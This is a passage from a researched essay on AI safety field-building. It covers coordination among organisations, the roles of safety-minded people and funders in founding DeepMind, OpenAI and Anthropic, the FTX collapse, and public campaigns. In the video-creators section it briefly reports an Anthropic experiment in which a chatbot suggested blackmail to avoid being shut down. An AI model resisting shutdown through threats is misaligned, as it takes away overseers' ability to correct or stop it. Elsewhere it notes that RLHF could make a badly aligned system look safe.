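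If he is right, the field loses very little when a new organisation starts. Most of its staff would otherwise contribute nothing to AI safety, and some might take jobs making AI more powerful. If it fails, they can take their new skills elsewhere. Hobbhahn thinks a new team can spend a year or so repeating or extending other people's studies, or taking on projects those people have no time for, and develop its own ideas later. He would like funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group.

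Hobbhahn also argues that if making AI safe is about as hard as building the atomic bomb or landing on the Moon, which took some 130,000 and 400,000 people, the field would have to become roughly a thousand times larger. Because he expected powerful AI soon, he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. At that rate it would have grown more than thirtyfold between 2022 and 2025, but by 80,000 Hours' count it grew less than threefold.

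Later figures partly support him. SPAR, a research training programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But low acceptance rates exaggerate the surplus, because one person may apply to several programmes. Kairos says that many of the extra applications are weaker, although the number of strong ones has grown too.

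Many fellowships leave places empty. If their standards are too high, a new programme could train good people they reject, but if their standards are right, it would mostly compete for the same few applicants. Someone could find out which is true by comparing the later work of applicants who were narrowly rejected with that of applicants who were narrowly accepted.

The larger weakness is the assumption that new organisations take almost no people or time from other work. They may take few junior researchers from it, but each organisation also needs a founder, a manager, mentors and a grantmaker's time. Suppose a new group hires four people who would otherwise be outside the field, and each does half as much as an experienced researcher, so together they add the equivalent of two experienced researchers. If the founder could have added the equivalent of three by running a programme that lacked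 a manager, the field is worse off.

Hobbhahn feared that operations staff would be hard to find, but changed his mind after starting Apollo. His experience and Kairos's complaint can both be right, because a finance or legal specialist needs little knowledge of AI safety, while someone who designs a training programme needs a good deal.

Copying research plans is most defensible as a short apprenticeship, or as a check on results that others rely on. Routine copying would increase overlap, and a team that spends its first year extending popular work will probably find its first original ideas close to that work. Hobbhahn's argument is therefore a stronger case for more employers than for more groups with the same plan.

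### Shared directories and maps

The cheapest remedy is to publish a list of what exists. AISafety.com collects lists of courses, communities, events, jobs, funders and organisations. Its founders built it because people kept telling them they couldn't find the right resources. According to *Resources for AI Safety*, 18 volunteers helped a core team of four build it on a very small budget, and the project's owner, Søren Elverlin, paid out of his own pocket. The project did not accept donations.

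Much of AISafety.com's content came from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer group that makes online tools for the field and held monthly calls to recruit helpers. The group's map, list of communities and calendar of training programmes all moved to the site, which takes its job listings from 80,000 Hours. AISafety.com has removed some of the overlap among directories by absorbing some and reusing others.

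A public list also reduces the number of conversations needed. By December 2024 the map showed 247 organisations and projects. They would need more than 30,000 conversations for every pair to compare plans, but only one map entry each. *Map of AI Safety v2* describes 16 categories and a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. The graveyard may be the most useful part for a founder, who can look up earlier attempts and ask the people involved why they stopped.

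The site was still active in 2026. Robertson, a member of its core team, announced a page of resources for people starting AI safety organisations. A May 2026 version, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, showed updates from the previous week to its lists of jobs, funders, advisers and volunteer projects.

It is hard to tell how much duplicated work the site has prevented, because a founder who finds an existing course and drops a plan for another leaves no record. The team asked visitors how likely they were to use or recommend the site, which would measure its popularity but not its effect on their plans. A better question would be whether the site had led them to drop a project, change it or join someone else's. Even a perfect directory would miss projects that people have just begun to plan.

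### Monthly calls in Europe

ENAIS tries to reach people at that earlier stage. It began with a temporary board of volunteers and a database in which members list their location, their interests and whether they are open to collaborating. By late 2024 it had added a newsletter and a monthly call for field-builders, usually on the last Tuesday. People from BlueDot Impact, Catalyze Impact, Future Matters and local groups in Berlin and Saarland have taken part.

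Each call lasts 25 minutes. If ten people attend every month, they spend 50 hours a year between them, just over one person's working week. One organiser could save that much time, enough to make up for the calls, by hearing that a colleague has already written a curriculum. But ten people have only two and a half minutes each, which is enough to announce a plan and arrange another conversation, but not to settle who should carry out the plan.

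ENAIS also advises people who want to start city or national groups. It refers university organisers to Kairos, though it will speak to them briefly to make the introduction. This is one of the few clear divisions of labour in the field. ENAIS wants experienced professionals to lead the city groups because it thinks they will attract others like themselves.

The network was still running in 2026. It advertised for an executive director in autumn 2025 and recruited local organisers for a course called AI Safety Collab that winter. It has also offered its own intermediate course on AI policy. Europeans set up the network to connect projects, and it now runs projects itself. This gives it more to offer members but also makes it another provider in an area where BlueDot and others already teach.

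### One organisation for university groups

Support for university groups has moved furthest towards a single provider. Kairos started in mid-2024, and Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an early grant of $886,285 for advising, workshops and mentorship. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, later closed its own funding programme for university groups and gave Kairos responsibility for most of the AI safety groups. It already preferred to hand over small-grant programmes where it could, but had previously seen no suitable candidate to take over this one.

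Pathfinder, Kairos's programme for student organisers, has offered new groups $500 to start with, then money for meals, rooms and other expenses. It pairs each organiser with a more experienced one and provides dozens of articles on running a group, so that students don't have to work everything out again at each university. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

Kairos has also taken over SPAR and the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops that help people move into AI safety and biosecurity. In 2026 Coefficient gave Kairos $50 million for two years, or $25 million a year, which is about a sixth of what Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. Kairos has grown from three staff to 12 since January and wants 18 by the end of the year.

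Some of the money will pay for a shared database called Talent Commons. At present, an employer may never hear of a person it needs, even when a training programme knows that person is excellent. Participating organisations will record information about applicants and trainees who agree to it. They can see everything in their profile, add to it or leave the system. Kairos is testing the database with several American organisations, and would later like to use it to build a common application form for research programmes.

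A common form would spare applicants from writing the same answers many times. A shared database, however, could make programmes' judgements less independent. Today a person whom one programme underrates can start afresh with another, but if the second programme reads the first one's notes, a single mistake may hurt the applicant's chances across the whole field. Letting employers see others' assessments only after forming their own would avoid some of this.

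The university handover is the clearest case of coordination changing who does what. It replaced a funder's programme with one run by specialists, and students now have an obvious place to ask for help. But if Kairos gives bad advice, more than 100 organisers may receive it at once.

### Meetings by invitation

The field's leaders have long met in private. The Centre for Effective Altruism's annual gathering began in 2016. According to *Leaders Forum*, organisers renamed it the Coordination Forum in 2020 to stress coordination and decision-making, and from 2022 they called it the Meta Coordination Forum. It covers effective altruism as a whole, while the Centre's Summit on Existential Security, held again in 2026, is only for leaders in work on existential risk.

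These meetings are small enough for people to discuss plans they wouldn't publish. Participants write memos, vote on which ones deserve attention and answer surveys about priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, for example, asked 25 of them which skills and hires would be most valuable. A shorter version for other organisations drew only seven responses, too few to show much about how people outside the meetings see the same questions.

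The organisers mostly publish opinions about priorities. They seldom report that two groups merged or that someone cancelled a project as a result, though such agreements might well stay private. It is also unclear what resources this coordination takes, but they include several days of time from the people who are hardest for the field to replace.

The results of a summit survey depend on who was invited. At the 2026 summit, 43 of 59 survey respondents wanted more work on the danger that a small group of humans uses AI to seize power. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen people with similar views, given them widely read memos in favour of this priority, polled them, and then presented the result as what leaders believe. He thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter proposed judging the summit's diversity by whether the organisers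 had invited the strongest critics from groups such as PauseAI, MIRI and academic machine learning. He didn't know exactly who had been invited, but expected the summit to get a medium score.

An organiser replied that participants' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. An attendee thought that about half of five neglected schools of thought were decently represented. The organisers could settle part of the dispute next time by asking the same questions before they send out any memos and again after the meeting. If opinions converge only in the second set of answers, the event is producing some of the agreement found in its survey.

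### Published requests for projects

Funders can reduce overlap by publishing requests for the projects they want. Many potential founders then learn about a gap, and the funder chooses among those who apply. If 20 teams each spend three days on a proposal, they use 60 working days in total, much less than is lost when two teams of five spend a year building the same thing. Requests also move the duplication to the proposal stage, where the funder can compare all the competing plans.

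This works only if founders find the requests and need that funder's money. The funder bulletin helps founders find requests by collecting opportunities from different funders and referring readers to AISafety.com's funding list. The bulletin is newer than the list and partly overlaps with it, but adds each funder's reasoning and recent news. Requests also depend on good people being ready to apply, which is why Coefficient now searches for founders itself.

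The site grantmaking.ai will be a public database of projects that need money, with signals of how far to trust each one, so that several donors can find the same project without each searching separately. Sharing these signals saves donors work, but it also makes them more likely to repeat each other's mistakes. The first grant round will fund between 20 and 200 projects, depending on their size. The site began in 2026, so it is too early to know whether donors will use it.

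### The proposed umbrella body

Some organisers want more than a directory or a monthly call. An organiser in Zurich proposes starting with city groups, combining them into national organisations and eventually joining those into an international network. The network would share resources, distribute money and start groups where none exist. The proposal is modelled on the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and gives each of its student groups about $1,000 a year in basic funding. At that rate, funding 100 AI safety groups would cost about $100,000 a year.

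Starting with local groups lets organisers find out whether anyone in a city will come to meetings before they hire national staff. National bodies can also work in the local language and get to know the country's officials. But the plan needs strong organisations in many countries, most of which don't have one yet. According to the proposal, ENAIS is a good start but has too little money to play this role.

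Another proposal is for BlueDot Impact to map the whole field, study how its parts affect one another and lead other organisations towards a common plan. BlueDot's strategy for 2025 included a team to "build the plan for AI safety", alongside its training work. A central plan could identify neglected work that no single group notices, but organisations would have to trust BlueDot, which competes with them for funds and recruits, to decide what each of them should do.

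As of late 2026, no umbrella body covers the whole field. Kairos comes closest, but it deals with recruitment and training rather than research or policy.

### Why sharing information is not enough

An advocate who has worked on coordination among American AI safety groups found that it helped somewhat but had limits. The groups have different funders, principles and interests, so learning about one another's work does not make them choose a single task and drop the rest.

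Knowing about an overlap helps when one of the groups has a better option it can switch to. Suppose two groups plan the same project, which would be worth 10 if one of them did it. If both do it, the total is 12, and each can claim 6. If another project is worth 7, either group does better by switching once they learn of the overlap, and the total rises to 17. But if neither can get funding for the second project, or both value it at only 4, both will stay with the first even when they know about the overlap, and the total remains 12.

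Two volunteers building the same directory are usually in the first position, and a short call may be all they need. Campaigners are more often in the second. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to development, whereas the French centre CeSIA works on defining "red lines", or unacceptable risks, partly because it thinks even rival states could agree on them. CeSIA sees red lines as a good candidate for a policy many groups could support together, but a group that believes only a halt is safe has little reason to spend time on risk thresholds.

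Funders can change what groups do in cases where sharing information can't. Coefficient was able to reorganise support for university groups because it was paying for that support. It has no such power over PauseAI US, whose director already accuses it of withholding money from her group.

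## Case histories of field-building: new AI companies and the FTX collapse

Duplicated work mostly wastes time and money. Critics of field-building also make a much more serious charge, that people worried about AI helped create the companies now building it. The evidence is stronger for introductions and investments, which leave records that other people can check. The influence of a book or a conference mostly has to be inferred, even when a founder later praises it.

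### DeepMind

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to MIRI's own history, its founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, realised over the next three years that such an AI might not be friendly, and that making it friendly would be hard. The institute organised a conference called the Singularity Summit, which the investor Peter Thiel funded.

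In August 2010, after a year of trying to get an invitation, Demis Hassabis gave a talk there on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could match people at any intellectual task. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that the talk was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised at the start.

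MIRI doesn't dispute this. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that MIRI introduced Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg to their first major funder, and list this among the effects MIRI now regards with "ambivalence or regret". But fear of AI doesn't seem to have motivated Thiel. He had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest worry was that the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive.

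A warning about AI did lead to a later investment. About two years after the Summit, Elon Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow humanity there. Musk hadn't thought of that. According to Metz and colleagues, he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

Other claims about DeepMind's funding are overstated. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) calls Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, a "critical early investor" in DeepMind. Tallinn corrected a similar statement in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He did not take part in the first round, and his fund ended up with about 1% of the company after investing in the next two.

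### OpenAI

Musk also helped start OpenAI, and his fear of AI is much better documented than Thiel's. At his birthday party in July 2015, he argued with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who thought humans and digital minds should compete and the best should win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. OpenAI grew out of a dinner he had a few weeks later with Sam Altman and several researchers. Metz and colleagues write that Musk was motivated by his belief that Page was dangerously wrong and by his anger that Google had bought DeepMind.

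Landau-Taylor traces OpenAI to a different event, a 2015 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, and months later both were among OpenAI's founders. The order of events is documented, but it doesn't show that the conference changed what either man did. Musk already had reasons for what he did, and may have gone to the conference because of them.

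In a February 2023 post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". This is a founder's own account, but Altman wrote it seven years after the event, and he had an obvious reason to exaggerate because Yudkowsky was publicly accusing companies like his of endangering everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the remark in their book as something Altman "once claimed".

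Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a machine much smarter than people could escape human control, is another likely influence. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) calls its effect on the debate about AI "outsize". Before they founded the company, Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and Altman praised it on his blog in early 2015. Neither said in those posts that the book had persuaded him to build AI, and Bostrom didn't advise readers to do so.

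Landau-Taylor reports that Open Philanthropy, one of the field's funders, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit, and that Holden Karnofsky joined its board. The grant came more than a year after OpenAI's founding, so it can't have caused the founding, but it was large by the standards of the time. Musk gave about $38 million in the early years, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). Microsoft then put in $1 billion in 2019, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's grant.

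The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that Musk now thinks founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow. He isn't a neutral witness, because he runs a rival company, xAI, and a jury had rejected his lawsuit against OpenAI two months earlier (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But the remark also counts against Musk, which makes it somewhat more believable.

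### Anthropic

Anthropic has the closest ties to the field. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in a long debate about MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before he worked in technology. By 2017 he was at OpenAI, where he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety and worried about an arms race between AI developers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects this evidence to show that AI executives didn't invent their warnings to sell products. The evidence does show that, but it also supports the critics, because Amodei feared an arms race and went on to start another competitor.

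Amodei disliked the commercial direction that OpenAI took after the Microsoft deal. Metz and colleagues report that he and others unsuccessfully asked the board to remove Altman, then left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, intending to build AI under tight controls, as effective altruists thought it should be built.

People connected with the field also funded the company's first years. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022. Landau-Taylor puts the share from Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, at $500 million, which would be about 70% of the two rounds combined. In 2023, Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion.

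There were family ties too. Landau-Taylor notes that Karnofsky had been Amodei's roommate, that he is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who also co-founded Anthropic, and that he left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

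### Mechanize

The newest case is Mechanize, a company that Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded in 2025. All three came from Epoch, a research group co-founded by Besiroglu that studies trends in AI and had received money from AI safety funders. Mechanize makes simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do office jobs, and its founders hope to automate the whole economy.

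Holly Elmore of PauseAI US publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". He replied that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI and spent it on speeding AI up. He said Mechanize had separate investors and didn't plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's data or tools. He also rejected the idea that a past donor to his employer could bind him for life.

Barnett had publicly argued against slowing AI for more than two years before the company began. The word "traitor" doesn't fit him well, because he didn't abandon a position he had used to win support. One of the more careful critics thought that the word "meaningful" gave him a lot of leeway, but objected mainly to the effect on trust. Funders want forecasters with varied opinions, but if some leave to build AI, funders may start to support only people who already agree with them.

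Another commenter blamed Epoch's leaders for either misdescribing the organisation or hiring carelessly. Both complaints assume that Epoch owed its funders something beyond the research they paid for. Some people suggested a time limit, like a non-compete period for former employees, but nobody seems to have agreed on one with Epoch beforehand.

Barnett's assurances also don't cover the skills people gain from the work. A researcher who spends years studying how AI improves learns which kinds of training data are scarce and what companies might pay for them. He can take that knowledge to a new company without misusing any grant.

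### How FTX's failure hit the field

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Landau-Taylor describes Bankman-Fried, its chief executive, as the second-largest donor to effective altruism until his arrest for fraud. His charitable Future Fund had opened in February 2022, with AI safety among its priorities. By the end of June, it had committed more than $130 million to grants and investments in all fields. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

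Some groups also had to give money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The total loss to AI safety groups is unclear because the fund also supported other causes, such as preventing pandemics.

The field lost money that it wouldn't have had without FTX, but people had already made plans around that money. Someone who had left a job or signed a lease because of a promised grant could end up worse off than if the Future Fund had never existed. The collapse also left the field more dependent on Good Ventures.

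Damage to reputation is harder to measure, because some of effective altruism's powerful opponents are angry about things other than fraud. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom", a complaint that could have arisen without FTX.

Landau-Taylor thinks that many effective altruists had believed they were unusually willing to act in everyone's interest, and that Bankman-Fried's arrest shattered this belief. Bankman-Fried was partly a product of the effective altruism movement's recruiting. As a student he met William MacAskill, one of its founders, who encouraged him to earn to give. MacAskill had argued that a rich donor could do many times more good than a charity worker.

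Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, went further. He thought FTX was unusual in scale but not in its causes. He saw the same habits elsewhere in the movement, including carelessness about honesty and a readiness to push ahead with plans based on naive consequentialism, the idea that a good enough expected result justifies breaking ordinary rules. He admitted he wasn't confident about the details. One fraud isn't enough to establish how common such habits are, but nobody stopped a very prominent member who had them.

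Habryka applied the same doubt to Anthropic. Its safety plan relied on trusting the people in charge, and he said he was only slightly better at judging their character than he had been at judging that of FTX's leaders.

### The closing of the Lightcone Offices

Habryka acted on these doubts when he and Pace closed a shared workspace in Berkeley on 24 March 2023. Lightcone had opened it in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related subjects. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) explains the decision and estimates that 500 to 600 people used the space, including guests and people who came for parties.

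Each month, the offices cost about $70,000 in rent, $35,000 in food and drink, and $5,000 in contractors' time. Staff time added about $75,000 a year. If those costs held throughout, the total was about $2.2 million, or $4,000 per user. The rent was about 50% higher than necessary because Lightcone had started in a flexible WeWork space and kept putting off a long lease.

Habryka worried less about the price than about whether helping the surrounding community grow was valuable. He had assumed it was, because he thought the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this even before FTX failed. By January 2023 he thought it likely enough that growth was harmful that he could no longer justify work which "pretty indiscriminately" accelerated everything around him.

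His colleague Ben Pace also had practical reasons. Running two sites took up too much staff time, and an office gave him few chances to experiment. He had hoped that members would invest in one another, but he saw few new projects between people who hadn't known each other for a long time. Trainees from the programme now called MATS came for two and a half months, but he would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then support only the best.

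Pace was also unhappy with the people the offices attracted. Lightcone had invited many people because they had major funding or good standing in the community, and he came to doubt that most of them had done great work or cared much about ethics. One member told him it was often hard to tell whether a newcomer was curious about research or trying to find out how to get rewarded. Habryka regretted giving in to pressure to exclude interesting but socially awkward people.

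But Pace became more hopeful after interviewing the leaders of the three organisations based there and 13 other members, who described several benefits he hadn't known about. Habryka also suspected that part of his gloom was ordinary dislike of seeing his social circle become more professional. Neither man gave up on field-building for good. Lightcone later turned a nearby inn into Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and workshops, which is closer to what Pace had said he wanted.

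### The argument that field-building has done net harm

Habryka had written a longer list of his worries in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. He believed talk about AI risk had mostly made people excited about AGI and eager to build it first. People who worried about the risk had also done a large share of the work that made AI more powerful. He thought this was probably because thinking about AGI all day makes someone better at building it, although the community might simply attract clever people who are open to strange ideas.

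Safety research could do harm as well. Habryka's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He guessed that it had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so helped set off a race between Microsoft and Google. The method could also make a badly aligned system look safe, so people would take the problem less seriously.

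He also suspected that much so-called alignment research aimed mainly to make the field look legitimate. In the comments on the post, he estimated that such research accounted for about 70% of the field's money and full-time staff. Another commenter guessed 10% to 20%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, estimated about 10% for his company's two alignment teams, or 20% during one earlier project. The estimates may differ partly because each person counted different people as part of the field, and Shah thought that they also disagreed about how useful the experiments were. The estimates vary too widely for the claim to give the argument much support.

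Landau-Taylor adds that the harm was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, why they expected a campaign about AI risk to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He says they agreed this could well happen but gave no argument that the benefits would be larger. He also blames effective altruist conferences, where the leaders of AI companies could speak and recruit from 2015 onwards. He expects the same mistake with governments. If activists convince the United States government that AI is the key to the future, he thinks the government will build AI for its military, as it has done with other powerful technologies.

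Habryka and Landau-Taylor agree about much of the history but not about why it matters. Habryka thinks humanity is much more likely to survive if it has more time to prepare. Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to expect AGI soon, and says if it were coming soon, he would want it even sooner, before American institutions decline further. His essay is therefore a case that the movement failed by its own standards. It gives little support to the claim that the movement made the world worse, since he doesn't accept that a delay would have helped.

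### The reply from Bergal and Habryka

The dispute came up again in 2026, when Asya Bergal published her case for field-building. One commenter wrote that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of field-building, it has probably done a lot of net harm so far. Bergal answered that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement against catastrophic risks. She thinks a world with neither the companies nor the movement would be in more danger, because AI would have arrived only somewhat later and fewer people would have been ready for it.

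Habryka similarly argued that the movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and that it is one of the few places people look for ideas about what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. But he still found it plausible, though not obvious, that field-building had done much more harm than good.

Their rule about counting is fair, but it doesn't determine whether the harm or the benefit is larger. That depends on how much of each would have happened anyway.

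### What would have happened otherwise

Thiel's money probably made the most difference to DeepMind in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. Without the Summit, Hassabis might have reached him some other way or found another backer, but he evidently thought the meeting was worth a year's effort. Thiel's money soon mattered less. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their services to large technology companies, and the bidding reached $44 million. Around then, Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

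The effect on timing is the chance that DeepMind would otherwise have failed, multiplied by the delay its absence would have caused. If the chance was 50% and the delay two years, MIRI's introduction brought AI forward by a year on average. If the chance was 10% and the delay six months, it brought AI forward by less than three weeks. The known facts don't rule out either estimate.

OpenAI is the harder case for defenders of the field. Google was already working on large language models, but it hurried to release its own chatbot only after ChatGPT succeeded. That suggests OpenAI sped up the race between companies, even if Google would have invented most of the same things itself. Musk helped found OpenAI partly in reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind, so treating the companies separately may understate the effect of the 2010 introduction.

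Anthropic probably added less. Its founders were already building language models at OpenAI, and many of them might have stayed or gone to Google. But Anthropic gave OpenAI another strong rival, and FTX's money arrived before any from Amazon or Google.

It also matters who would have led the industry instead. One commenter on LessWrong had expected AGI to come from finance or ordinary technology companies, and considered the dominance of DeepMind and OpenAI a clear improvement. There is some evidence for this. Before they sold DeepMind, its founders demanded that Google keep the technology out of military use and let an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they turned it down. But the conditions may not have had much lasting effect, since Google dropped its pledge against AI weapons in 2025.

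The benefits need the same test, because some of the concern about AI would exist without the movement. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. In politics, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that campaign groups favouring AI safety have become a major source of election money and that voters want regulation. But Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, began to campaign about the danger in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how fast the technology was improving. The movement can't take credit for the alarm that ChatGPT caused without also accepting some of the blame for ChatGPT.

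Field-building's more distinctive contribution was probably preparation. When officials and journalists became worried, they could find researchers who had worked on the problem for years, along with arguments and policy proposals. Much of this would have been hard to produce quickly. This benefit seems large enough to make it uncertain whether field-building did more good than harm, but not large enough to show that it did.

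The past record is also a weaker guide to new projects than it may seem. Bergal argues that so much commercial money now goes into AI that one more course or fellowship can hardly speed up its development, while safety work is still small enough for each new person to matter. This is plausible for most programmes, though some of their graduates take jobs making AI more powerful.

Habryka would judge projects by the incentives people face afterwards. He expects harm from projects that send people to places where they are rewarded for building stronger AI or gaining personal power, and good from projects that put people in jobs where they help others understand what is happening. Sending recruits to Anthropic would have failed this test. Epoch would probably have passed, because it paid Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil to help others understand AI, though they later left to found Mechanize.

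## Case histories of public campaigns: violence, political attack and disputed aims

For years, many people in AI safety avoided publicity. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (people outside the subculture) gives two reasons. They feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence, and they thought a small group of very clever people with enough money could solve the problem on their own. So they tried to persuade researchers, executives and officials in private. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Many of the people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

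This "inside game" had some successes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists Britain's AI Security Institute, safety testing requirements in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency rules. Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

### The turn to the public

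In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but in September 2025 they published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

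In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because a short PauseAI protest he had attended seemed too easy to ignore. He later organised a march called Stop the AI Race, which gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 and drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said her own group's protests are small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

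### Paid work with video creators

Online video reaches far more people than a march. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started a programme in 2025 to pay for videos and other media about AI safety. It has funded 30 projects, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh co-founded, trains experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they publish must be about AI's effects on society, including topics such as jobs and extinction.

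ControlAI, a British advocacy group, gets most of its YouTube audience by paying for videos on other people's channels. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. View counts measure plays, and experiments are a better way to find out whether a video changed anyone's mind.

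Creators also reach people the field has mostly missed. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow born in Kenya, talks mainly about AI and work, and about 70% of her audience are women.

But the pursuit of views can distort the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the research, but its success gives Spartz an incentive to look for the most frightening detail next time.

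The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". In American politics, dark money usually means spending by groups that don't reveal their donors. FLI and ControlAI talk openly about their programmes, and FLI publishes its budget, so the spending is hardly secret. But viewers can't always tell who ultimately paid for a video. A group could address that part of the complaint by naming its main donors as well as itself.

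The word "propaganda" doesn't fit Green well. ControlAI paid to reach his viewers, but he evidently doesn't agree with it. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed, without sponsorship, both critics of the AI companies' hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Super PACs against "doomers"

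The AI industry has its own campaign, with much more money. In August 2025 a group of super PACs called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in promised funding. (A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group aims to support candidates who favour its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who don't. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million, about 60 times the yearly cost of FLI's video programme, and said its total was $140 million.

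Super PACs backed by people in the AI industry call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. But research by the Seismic Foundation, which is run by marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to relationships. If so, safety advocates can have caused only a small part of that dislike.

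Most of this opposition would probably have come without the public campaigns. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a fairly mild bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and protect whistleblowers. Several leading AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, but 99 senators voted to remove the proposal. Leading the Future began the month after that vote, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and before most of the paid videos appeared. This order of events suggests that the industry was responding mainly to the threat of regulation.

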